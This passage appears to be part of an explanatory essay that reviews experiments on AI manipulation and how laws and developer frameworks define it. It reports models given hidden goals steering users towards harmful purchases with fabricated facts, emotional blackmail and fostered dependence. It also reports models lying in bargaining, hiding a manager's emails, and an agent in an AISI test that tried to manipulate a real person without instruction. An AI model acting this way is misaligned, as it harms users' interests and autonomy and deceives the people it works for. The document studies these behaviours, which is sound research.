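In the policy conversations, telling the model to use manipulative cues more than tripled how often it used them but made no detectable difference to any outcome. Participants found the model equally helpful with or without this instruction, and rated it slightly less balanced with the instruction (3.5 out of 5) than without it (3.7).

Instructing the model to use cues made a statistically significant difference in three of twelve comparisons across the three subjects. In finance, it made people surer of their views, and in health, it had more effect on both measures of belief. The researchers didn't count the cues in the finance and health conversations because they had checked their automated judge only on policy. The finding that more cues don't mean more persuasion therefore rests mainly on the policy conversations.

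One likely reason is that most of the persuasion came from the arguments. Both versions of the model argued for one side at length, and in the large political experiments described earlier, facts and evidence persuaded people best. Manipulative cues in nearly a third of replies may not add much to that.

Some cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, may put people off. Conversations that contained these appeals were less likely to change participants' beliefs. Conversations that maligned a group, or raised doubts about the people and institutions around the participant, were more likely to change them. No cue was reliably associated with what participants did afterwards.

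These correlations don't show whether the cues caused the outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned the prompts, but not when the model used each cue. The model may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting its arguments, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure even if it helped a little. The researchers also tested several cues against four outcomes and report no correction for multiple comparisons, which makes it more likely that some of the associations arose by chance.

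Fear and guilt were among the tactics the model used most, which is odd if they really do backfire. The model may have been imitating human campaigners, who use them anyway. But it may also have been trying to find the most effective tactic. It had one conversation with each person and never learned the results of the others, so even then it would have had to rely on what human text suggests about persuasion.

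#### What the numbers can't show

The automated judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of hard ones. Experts and members of the public also disagreed about the hard examples, and the experts agreed only weakly with the judge. A vivid description of a real danger is easily mistaken for an appeal to fear, so some of the 8.8 per cent may be honest persuasion.

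The efficacy results compare a one-sided chatbot with one-sided cards, but a comparison with an honest chatbot would be more useful. The chatbot's advantage in finance may come partly from letting people ask questions about an unfamiliar subject. In health, the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users. Participants also found the chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable. When given only a covert goal, it was worse than the cards at making people surer of their choice.

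Results from one country don't apply everywhere either. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more willing to act, but their existing views strengthened less.

### Teaching the tactics

An earlier and much smaller experiment included the missing comparison with an honest assistant. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss either purchases or emotional problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Someone choosing a fitness tracker, for example, could buy one that met their needs, buy one well over budget, buy one with a costly subscription, or pre-order one that might not exist.

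The neutral assistant tried to help. The second assistant had a hidden goal. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of two other options, and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

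| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and taught tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in purchases, 35.8 per cent with the neutral assistant and 62.3 per cent with the hidden goal. With either set of figures, the hidden goal made harmful switches much more common, and adding the list of tactics made almost no further difference.

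The list of tactics may have made the assistant easier to catch. Among people discussing purchases, 28.9 per cent of those whose assistant had been taught tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13.2 per cent of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal and none of those with the neutral assistant. Most participants still called all three assistants helpful.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but their second assistant was also given the participant's personality traits and told to reason about that person's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. A model with those instructions hardly needs a list of tactics, and the second assistant may have used many of the same tactics as the third. The study breaks down tactics only for the third assistant, which used charm and pleasant feelings more often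 than guilt. It used urgency and distraction more often with shoppers, and guilt more often with people in emotional difficulty.

With only about 39 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the tactics. There may be one for purchases, where the assistant taught the tactics shifted participants' ratings of the options somewhat more, but it shifted them less for emotional problems. The choices were also hypothetical, and people might look more carefully at a fitness tracker they were paying for.

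Together, the experiments by Sabour and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a company with no expertise in manipulation can end up with a manipulative assistant just by giving a capable model an undisclosed goal that conflicts with the user's interests.

### How tactics change over a conversation

A model with a goal might change tactics as a conversation goes on. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,000 scenarios, each played out over four turns by 13 models. GPT-4o played the users, who included people seeking comfort, comparing products or making plans for their lives. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and decided for itself how to reply. Another copy of GPT-4o read the model's private notes and replies, then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics.

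On average, the models began by blurring the issue, agreeing with the user's mistakes, or suggesting that the user was being oversensitive. Invented facts, false claims of authority and insincere concessions were most common in the middle of the conversation. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence came mostly towards the end. Two of the 15 tactics, flatly denying what the user remembered and refusing to admit an error the user had pointed out, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations.

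Yue and colleagues read this as a staged campaign that first frames the problem, then distorts the facts and finally applies pressure. The pattern could also arise without a plan. A model that only responds to the user's last message would turn to pressure late, because by then a user who hasn't given in has run out of other objections. The scoring also contributes, since one sign of encouraging dependence is withholding a solution for at least two turns, which can't happen in the first turn. Evidence of a plan would have to come from individual conversations, such as private notes in the first turn that describe a tactic the model uses in the third.

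The researchers also varied the instructions for two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to give complete information and respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. When they pushed it harder towards its target, the scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. These changes are what we would expect if manipulation comes from pursuing a goal, but other results fit that explanation less well. Invented facts and false authority became rarer under both sets of instructions. With GPT-5.4, neither set made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

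*CogManip* is less useful for judging which tactics work. Emotional blackmail had the strongest association with its simulated user giving in, whereas guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion among the real people in the DeepMind studies. The simulated user was told to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time whenever the assistant targeted a weakness, so the instructions partly determined how often it gave in. The same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance. Its manipulation scores had a correlation of only 0.459 with those of human annotators, which makes small differences between models or tactics hard to trust.

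### Permission, penalties and difficulty

Researchers can vary how much a model gains from manipulation to test whether that gain is why it manipulates. Zaman and colleagues did this in June 2026 with six models and six tasks, across 13,590 scenarios. They varied the framing of the instructions in five steps, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, and varied the incentive to succeed and the difficulty of succeeding honestly in three steps each. For example, a seller had a good product at the easiest level and one with several serious defects at the hardest.

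| Task | What the researchers counted | What affected it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over tokens | Overstating how much one values them | Incentive |
| Contributing to a village fund | Keeping tokens back | Framing |
| Sorting a manager's emails | Hiding important messages on an unwelcome topic | Framing |
| Debating before jurors | Moving jurors towards a false claim | Difficulty |
| Selling a product | Misleading or false answers | Difficulty |
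| Rating candidates on a committee | Overrating a favoured candidate in private | Difficulty |

Zaman and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the model misrepresents. Instructions and incentives mattered most when the model misrepresented or chose its own actions, while difficulty mattered most when it made claims about the world. They based this explanation on five of the tasks, then correctly predicted that framing would matter most in the email task. With only six tasks, though, the difference between the two groups could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.106).

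The bargaining task comes closest to the penalty test for separating imitation from goal pursuit. At the highest level, the penalty for misstating one's valuation was so large that lying was bound to lose more than it gained. The five models that work through a problem before answering almost stopped lying. The sixth, Llama 3.3, answers without doing so, and its rate of lying barely changed. Its overall rate of 9.5 per cent was the lowest of the six, but it didn't seem to take the penalty into account.

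The five reasoning models seem to have lied as a means to an end, and Llama out of something more like habit. But a large penalty also signals that whoever set up the game disapproves of lying, and the five might have complied with that without calculating anything. A better test would set the penalty slightly below and then slightly above the gain from lying, to see whether the behaviour changes at that point. Llama was also the only one of the six models that didn't reason first, so it may not be typical of models that don't. The result may not extend to tactics such as shame, because overstating a number is a plain lie.

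Mentioning rewards in the prompt had much less effect. Telling a seller that it would earn 100 points per sale hardly changed how often it misled the buyer. Zaman and colleagues conclude that an incentive stated in a prompt does nothing unless it changes the actual payoffs. Their committee task is an exception, because its incentive was also just a sentence in the prompt and it had a sizeable effect. A safer conclusion is that restating a goal the model already has increases manipulation only a little. That is compatible with the DeepMind simulations, where manipulation increased sharply when a goal was introduced.

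Instructions about how to behave did make a difference in some tasks. In the email task, the model sorted messages for a product manager, and its system prompt hinted that the company would rather he heard less about a topic such as billing complaints. When told never to let the topic affect their choices, five of the six models hid hardly any of these messages, but Llama still hid about a fifth of the important ones. When given permission to hide them, four models did so at rates from 25 to 72 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never hid any, whatever the instructions.

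An investment firm could therefore reduce some manipulation by forbidding it in the system prompt. Forbidding dishonesty also worked in the sales task, but overall, the quality of the product influenced misleading answers over three times as much as the wording of the instructions did. A firm with a poor fund to sell puts its assistant under pressure to mislead, whatever else the prompt says.

### When the task isn't to persuade anyone

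In the experiments by DeepMind, Sabour et al. and Yue et al., the model's goal was to influence a person. A model that uses guilt to win an argument is doing its assigned job by bad means. Manipulation in pursuit of a goal that didn't involve persuading anyone would be more worrying, because developers would have less reason to look for it.

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent working on a technical challenge tried to manipulate a real person without being told to, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence that it caused harm. AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent's persistence in pursuing its task.

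AISI cautions that it deliberately made the test permissive, with open internet access and some safeguards switched off, unlike the conditions in which the public uses such models. Agents acted outside their remit in only 10 of 122 runs. In some runs, a set-up mistake made the challenge appear unsolvable in the intended way, although similar behaviour also occurred when the agent had everything it needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

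The incident shows that this route to manipulation is possible outside a simulation, but it is weak evidence of how common the route is. Imitation also remains a possible explanation, because human text contains many stories about people who talk their way past an obstacle, and an agent that believed it was in a fictional exercise might have been following one of them.

### Whether a model has a general tendency to manipulate

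Zaman and colleagues found little sign that some models are consistently more manipulative than others. They ranked their six models on each of the first five tasks, under the instructions that permitted manipulation. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relation. Four of the ten pairs of tasks were negatively correlated, and none had a correlation above 0.55. This suggests that a developer can't measure a model's tendency to manipulate on one task and use the result everywhere.

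This shows that a model's place in one of these rankings is a poor guide to its place in another, but it is weaker evidence against a general tendency. With six models, a single correlation must reach about 0.89 before we can be reasonably confident that it isn't chance, so even a moderate tendency would be easy to miss.

The tasks also measure different behaviours. The debate score depends on how far the jurors moved, which is efficacy, while the bargaining score counts lies, which is closer to propensity. The DeepMind studies give no reason to expect efficacy and propensity to correlate. The village score counts tokens a model kept for itself, which is selfish but need not influence anyone. A model could consistently play on people's guilt without any of these scores revealing it.

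Yue and colleagues scored 13 models on the same measure and found that four scored clearly higher for manipulation than each of the other nine: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6. These four were also among the most capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 was about as capable and scored much lower, so a developer can apparently make a model this capable without making it as manipulative. Every model in the comparison had a covert target and notes on the user's weaknesses. The scores therefore measure how models respond in that situation, and some of the models might behave well when working for an honest operator.

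Narrower tendencies may be more consistent. Llama took advantage of the others in the village task and hid emails, even when its instructions forbade such behaviour. That looks like a general weakness in following prohibitions, which would matter for manipulation in any task where a prohibition is the main safeguard. Among the reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.7 responded least to framing in both bargaining and the village task, but on the committee it overrated the candidate it was affiliated with.

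For now, a claim about a model's tendency to manipulate needs to specify the task, the instructions and the measure. A firm that wants to know whether its investment assistant would produce reply D should test it with its own system prompt and sales target, on users who mention a richer brother and users who don't. The firm should count the manipulative cues in the replies and separately check what users decide to do with their savings.

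## What harm manipulation does, and how developers and the law define it

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is harm done to a person's reasoning or autonomy by the way an influence works, whatever follows from it. Outcome harm comes from the belief or action that the influence produces. An investment firm can look for process harm by counting the manipulative cues in its assistant's replies, and for outcome harm by tracking what happens to its customers' savings. Reply D shames a user into moving half of £20,000 into a risky fund by dwelling on a richer brother, and whether a rule applies to it depends largely on which kind of harm the rule covers.

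The argument for treating process harm as its own category has three steps. First, influence can wrong or damage people without leaving them with a false belief. Second, checks for accuracy and lying can't detect that harm. Third, developers and regulators therefore need tests and remedies designed for it. The second step is fairly secure, since reply D would pass a perfect fact-checker and a perfect lie detector. The first and third face more serious objections.

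### What the damage consists of

El-Sayed and colleagues relate the two harms to the two forms of persuasion.

| | Rational persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Process harm | No | Yes, to autonomy or cognitive integrity |
| Outcome harm | Possible | Possible |

Honest persuasion can still cause harm. In one example, someone is given good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal and does so, but the child is allergic to an ingredient. In another, sound advice about diet leads a person to develop an eating disorder. All the harm in these cases is in the outcome, because nobody interfered with anyone's reasoning.

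Replies A and D give the same advice about the fund, so they lead to the same gain or loss, depending on the market. The process harm of reply D is the same whether the fund rises or falls.

The usual explanation of process harm is that manipulation undermines autonomy. People run their own lives partly by acting on reasons they accept. An adviser who uses shame, instead of offering reasons for the client to weigh, tries to bypass the client's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues follow a common view in philosophy that this makes manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

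Akbulut and colleagues go further, holding that manipulation always causes process harm because it tries to subvert a person's deliberation. This seems too strong for attempts that fail. If the user laughs at reply D and asks about the fund's fees, the assistant may have wronged them, but their reasoning is undamaged. But if only a being with a will of its own can show disrespect, a language model may not wrong anybody, and the complaint about disrespect belongs with the company that runs it.

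The damage is easier to see when reply D works. The user asked whether the fund suited them, then decided without finding out. They can't say what level of risk would change their mind, because risk played no part in the decision. If the market falls next month, they will have no basis for deciding whether to hold or sell. This can happen to someone with no false beliefs about the fund or the brother.

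### Whether only outcomes matter

Someone who cares only about results can say that this damage is just the risk of a bad outcome. A badly prepared investor is more likely to sell at the wrong time, but on this view, if that never happens, the investor has not been harmed.

El-Sayed and colleagues partly agree. One reason they target process harm is that manipulation leaves people less able to make a well-informed choice, which makes bad outcomes more likely. By this reasoning, even someone who cares only about outcomes should look for manipulative cues as a warning sign.

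The evidence for the warning sign is weak. Akbulut and colleagues hoped that a strong link between cues and effects would let developers estimate a model's impact before release, but found no consistent link. However, they measured how much people were influenced, not how well they chose. Reply A might persuade 40 users who can afford the risk, while reply D might persuade 40 who feel ashamed. Counting only how many users invested would show no difference between the two replies.

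Testing the process is also more practical, because outcomes arrive late and have many causes. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, an AI persuades people to track calories, which helps one person reach a healthy weight but harms another who is already underweight. A developer can't follow every user for years after a conversation, but it can read what the model wrote. Researchers also can't ethically let participants lose their savings in an experiment, so laboratory studies can only measure stand-ins for serious outcome harm.

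These are reasons to examine the process, but they don't show that process harm matters in its own right. Two assistants could leave their customers equally rich and content, even if one gave them reasons and the other shamed them without their realising it. Anyone who would still rather be a customer of the first assistant thinks that something besides the outcome matters, and no experiment could show whether they are right.

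### Manipulation that helps its target

Some manipulation benefits its target. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission discusses a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier lifestyle and help them quit smoking. Users may feel some discomfort, but the Commission thinks the long-term benefit to their health outweighs it.

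This example shows that manipulation can be worthwhile even if it is a *pro tanto* wrong. The smoker gains years of life but loses some control over a decision. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether the chatbot could have asked for consent first. Another of the Commission's examples is a system that teaches a foreign language subliminally, which the Commission does not consider manipulative if it works openly and users freely agree to it. If smokers would consent in the same way, the chatbot could provide the benefit without the process harm.

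Asking for consent first sometimes defeats the purpose. An employer that sends staff fake phishing emails as security training can't announce which emails are fake, but it can tell staff when they join that it runs such tests. It is harder to justify acting without consent when people would refuse even general consent to something that would help them. The benefit then has to be large enough to justify overriding their wishes.

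Influence can also benefit people other than the person influenced. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where registering people by default greatly increases the number of donors. People who need a kidney benefit, while a person who never thought about the form gains little except perhaps the satisfaction of being a donor. Carroll and colleagues note that critics could still call the default harmful because it bypasses deliberation.

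### Whether the harm is too vague to test for

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the automated judge and the human raters in the DeepMind studies often disagreed about hard examples. A sceptic could conclude that process harm is too vague to regulate. El-Sayed and colleagues say there is a widespread consensus that process harms are bad, whereas some outcome harms are disputed. But people who agree that manipulation is bad can still disagree about whether a particular reply is manipulative, so the consensus is of limited use to a tester.

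Outcome harm is not much more precise. The AI Act bans some manipulation that causes "significant harm" without defining the phrase. The Commission's guidelines list considerations, including the severity of the harm, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage can be reversed. They call for a case-by-case assessment and acknowledge that psychological harm is difficult to measure.

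Lawyers already apply vague standards to process. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they otherwise wouldn't. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour. The Court of Justice has held that accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

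So vagueness is a reason for caution in borderline cases, but reply D isn't borderline. A developer could test reply D's effects by showing users reply A a day later and asking whether they still want to invest. If many of them change their minds after learning about the fees and the bad year, reply D probably didn't persuade them with reasons. This test is imperfect because reply A also gives them new information. A better test would give two groups of users the same facts from the start and mention the brother to only one group.

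The remedies differ too, since reply D contains nothing to correct. A firm could instead disclose the assistant's sales target, let customers reverse a transfer within two weeks, or stop the assistant from raising family matters unrelated to the fund. The Commission recommends similar measures, including user controls and clear information about how a system works.

### Small harms and many users

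Reply D may do little damage to one person, but an assistant can repeat it to many people. Suppose 5 million people ask an assistant about their savings and 2 per cent of them get a reply like D. If a fifth of those 100,000 people move money they would otherwise have left alone, and each pays £50 in unnecessary fees, the total loss is £1 million. These figures are invented, but they show how the total loss can be large even when no customer loses enough to complain.

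Akbulut and colleagues argue that harms short of "significant" are worth studying because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. They therefore treat small changes in participants' choices as an indicator of a larger risk.

Whether the harms add up depends on their direction. Twenty thousand sets of unnecessary fees always add up to a larger loss. Small nudges to voters could cancel out if an assistant pushed half of them one way and half the other, but could decide a close election if it pushed them all the same way. One widely used model is more likely to push everyone the same way than thousands of human salespeople with different employers. Process harms don't cancel out, because each person's reasoning suffers regardless of what happens to anyone else's.

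Small influences can also add up in one person. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a long relationship with an AI system allows persuasion in steps too small to notice. A test of a single reply or a survey after a single conversation would miss this.

The Commission's guidelines are unclear about whether small harms to many people count as significant. They treat the number of people affected as relevant and tell regulators to consider cumulative effects, but they also state that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in every case. Under that last requirement, a loss of £50 per customer would probably never qualify, however many customers were affected.

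### Harmed compared with what?

To judge an outcome, we have to compare it with something. This is fairly simple with money, but much harder when the influence changes what the person wants, because that also changes the standard for judging the outcome.

Suppose a cautious saver talks to an investment assistant for a year, and their rating of their own appetite for risk rises from 3 out of 10 in January to 7 in December. They are now glad to own shares that they would have hated in January. Has the assistant harmed them?

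Carroll and colleagues reject the simplest answer, which is to count any significant departure from the January preferences as harm. They argue that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many of the changes are improvements. For example, a news service that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs every day.

The "natural shifts" proposal instead compares the person with how they would have changed without the system. If similar savers without an assistant went from 3 to 5 during the same year because the stock market was rising, the proposal attributes only 2 of the 4 points to the assistant. A related approach lets designers choose which parts of a person's state are delicate, such as moods or beliefs, and specify how those would naturally develop. The system should then have no incentive to change them in any other way.

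The weakness of this measure is that a natural change isn't necessarily good. The other savers may have become more willing to take risks because their friends were boasting about cryptocurrency. If an assistant calmly explained the dangers and its user stayed at 3, the user would be 2 points below the natural path. By this measure, that assistant would have distorted its user's preferences as much as the one that took them to 7.

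As with recommender systems, the result also depends on the alternative used for comparison. If that is a rival firm's assistant, whose customers typically reach 6, the distortion shrinks from 2 points to 1. Whoever picks the comparison can therefore determine how much harm is found. Carroll and colleagues observe that seemingly technical choices in such methods contain hidden value judgements.

They see more promise in asking people about their meta-preferences, or preferences about what to want or how to behave. For example, Meta could ask Facebook users how much time they would like to spend on the site next month and have the recommender take account of the answers. The saver could say in January how much risk they would be happy to grow into, and in December whether they approve of how they have changed. This approach relies on users' own judgement, but a platform may lose money by respecting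 the answers, and some preferences may be unethical to serve. The December answer would also come from someone the assistant has already changed, like the man in the earlier example who came to enjoy conspiracy theories.

Assessing process harm avoids much of this difficulty. We can establish that reply D influenced the user through shame without deciding how much risk the user ought to want. We still need a standard for good reasoning, and people will disagree about it, but it doesn't change whenever the user's preferences do. The baseline problem is therefore one of the better arguments for judging the process separately.

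### What the EU AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits a short list of practices, beginning with two kinds of manipulation. A company that breaks the prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission originally proposed to cover only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques because of amendments from the European Parliament.

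Point (a) of the list applies only if four conditions are met:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
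4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission interprets "purposefully" more broadly than the word suggests. Its guidelines cover techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, even if no human wanted the system to use them. According to the guidelines, this can happen when the training data is manipulative or when the system games human feedback. The ban doesn't apply to incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

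In one of the guidelines' examples, a provider builds a wellbeing chatbot to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, it falls under the ban whatever the provider intended. The ban also covers manipulation that people notice but can't resist.

Point (b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like point (a), it requires significant harm, but it does not require the system to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, since the people it protects may already find such decisions difficult. The Commission treats people in extreme poverty as covered, and sometimes people who are temporarily unemployed or deep in debt. It excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone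 can experience them, although exploiting them may fall under point (a).

The Commission justifies both bans largely by appeal to autonomy, saying they should prevent AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". Yet a system can do this and remain legal under Article 5 if significant harm isn't likely, as the smoking chatbot shows. Process harm is therefore a reason for the bans, but it isn't enough to trigger them unless outcome harm is also likely.

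That condition is defensible because advertising relies on emotion and habit, and a ban on every advert that exploits a bias would be impossible to enforce evenly. The Commission also argues that all of Article 5 should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. A lower fine for manipulation without significant harm would also have kept the penalty in proportion.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act to add two more bans to Article 5, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). They apply from 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Neither concerns how a chatbot influences its user.

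The manipulation bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5. The EU's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

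### Consumer law and the EU code of practice

EU consumer law is in one respect better suited to reply D, because it has no threshold of significant harm. An unfair practice that costs each customer £50 can break it. But regulators normally judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. That test is a poor fit for a remark about one user's brother, which is aimed at that user alone.

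The Court of Justice made this test somewhat more realistic in 2024, when it held that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. The Commission also allows regulators applying the AI Act to consider the effect on a specific person when the manipulation is highly personalised. The Act therefore has the better test for tailored manipulation, but consumer law has the better one for small losses, and reply D involves both.

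American law has a different gap. Carroll and colleagues note that most state and federal laws on deceptive trade practices don't require proof of intent, because intent is so hard to establish. This makes the laws useful when nobody intended a chatbot's behaviour, but they are still poorly suited to reply D because they target deception.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary code for companies that develop the most capable general models. It lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks these companies should assess, along with cyberattacks and loss of control. The risk is the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe and do. Akbulut and colleagues say that both the code and the AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

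A company that follows the code has to examine how its model could affect a population, which helps address small harms spread across many people. The code doesn't require the company to stop its model from shaming an individual customer.

### How developers define it

El-Sayed and colleagues observed in 2024 that technology companies mostly governed outcome harms, for instance with policies against content that encourages self-harm. Such policies work well in clear-cut cases. Since then, developers have written more about manipulation itself, both in safety frameworks, which describe capabilities that would make a model dangerous, and in model specifications, which describe how a model should behave.

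#### Google

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google's baseline for measuring the additional harm is a world without generative AI.

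The framework calls this level exploratory, because research on severe risks from manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends fairly modest security for the model's weights, on the grounds that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself.

Google classifies the level under misuse, where a person exploits a model's abilities to cause harm. No such person is involved when a model learns to manipulate from thumbs-up ratings. The framework has a section on models that act against their developers' wishes, but the capabilities it tracks are stealth, awareness of the model's own situation and the ability to do AI research. The 2026 version introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover biological and other weapons and misaligned models, but not yet manipulation.

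Google DeepMind has also published two incompatible definitions of harmful manipulation for the same experiments. Akbulut and colleagues define it by the process and treat the outcome separately. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which presents the study to the public, defines harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". King contrasts this with beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest.

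King's two definitions cover only half of El-Sayed and colleagues' table. They leave out honest persuasion that ends in harm, because it is not beneficial, and manipulation that ends well, because it is not harmful. If the fund does well, for example, neither definition covers reply D.

#### OpenAI

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included persuasion among the severe risks that could prevent the company from releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk by other means, including its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

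One argument for this decision is that a threshold suits dangers that appear once a model can do a particular thing, such as help build a weapon, whereas damage from persuasion may build up gradually across many conversations. The drawback is that a test showing a model to be extremely persuasive no longer triggers any decision about release under that framework.

OpenAI sets rules for its models' behaviour in its Model Spec. The 2025 versions prohibit models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and count psychological manipulation and selective emphasis as forms of steering. The rule covers how a model influences users, so it applies even if the user comes to no harm. Whether it applies to reply D depends on whose agenda the model is pursuing. A model that has learned to seek approval is arguably pursuing its own, but a model with a sales target in its system prompt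 is pursuing the investment firm's.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's constitution, published in its current form in January 2026, treats manipulation separately from dishonesty. Under it, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also suggests that Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is influencing them.

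Reply D is accurate throughout, but it fails the requirement of relevance. The earlier warning to the user who needed the money for a house deposit would meet that requirement. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests, so the firm's sales target doesn't justify the reply.

A constitution of this kind describes what the company aims for in training. Claude Opus 4.7 still failed to disclose its affiliation when it argued for a favoured speaker in the committee experiment. Customers also can't sue over a breach of the constitution itself.

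### Reply D under each rule

For this comparison, the user is a healthy adult with a steady income, an investment firm has set the sales target, and the user moves £10,000 out of shame.

| Rule | What it counts | Does it catch reply D? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique and significant harm | Probably not | The shame may distort the decision, but significant harm isn't clearly likely |
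| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, and significant harm | No | Having a richer brother is not such a situation |
| AI Act, 2026 additions | Sexual images without consent and child abuse material | No | They don't cover influence on users |
| EU consumer law | Unfair practices likely to change an average consumer's decision | Possibly | It needs no significant harm, but the remark is aimed at one person |
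| EU Code of Practice | Risk of manipulation on a large scale | No, as a single reply | It asks companies to assess models |
| Google's capability level | Ability to cause severe harm by changing beliefs and behaviour | No | One sale is far below the threshold |
| King's public definition | Tricking people into harmful choices | Only if investing was harmful | It builds in the outcome |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe risks, no longer including persuasion | No | It doesn't track this capability |
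| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering users towards the model's own agenda | Perhaps | The sales target belongs to the firm |
| Anthropic's constitution | Exploiting weaknesses, or emotional appeals that are inaccurate or irrelevant | Yes | The brother's wealth is irrelevant to the fund |

The verdict on Article 5(1)(a) is the least certain. A regulator would have to show that a loss was reasonably likely, but over ten years the fund is more likely to make money than lose it, judging by its record. If the user needed the £10,000 within months, a fall of a third would be much more serious, and the same words from the assistant might then be illegal.

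The answers also depend on the customer. Suppose the customer is 84 and confused about money, and the assistant exploits that confusion as well as the brother. Article 5(1)(b) could then apply, because the guidelines specifically mention systems that exploit older people's reduced capacities to sell them deceptive investments. An investigator would still have to find the conversation, which the customer may not remember.
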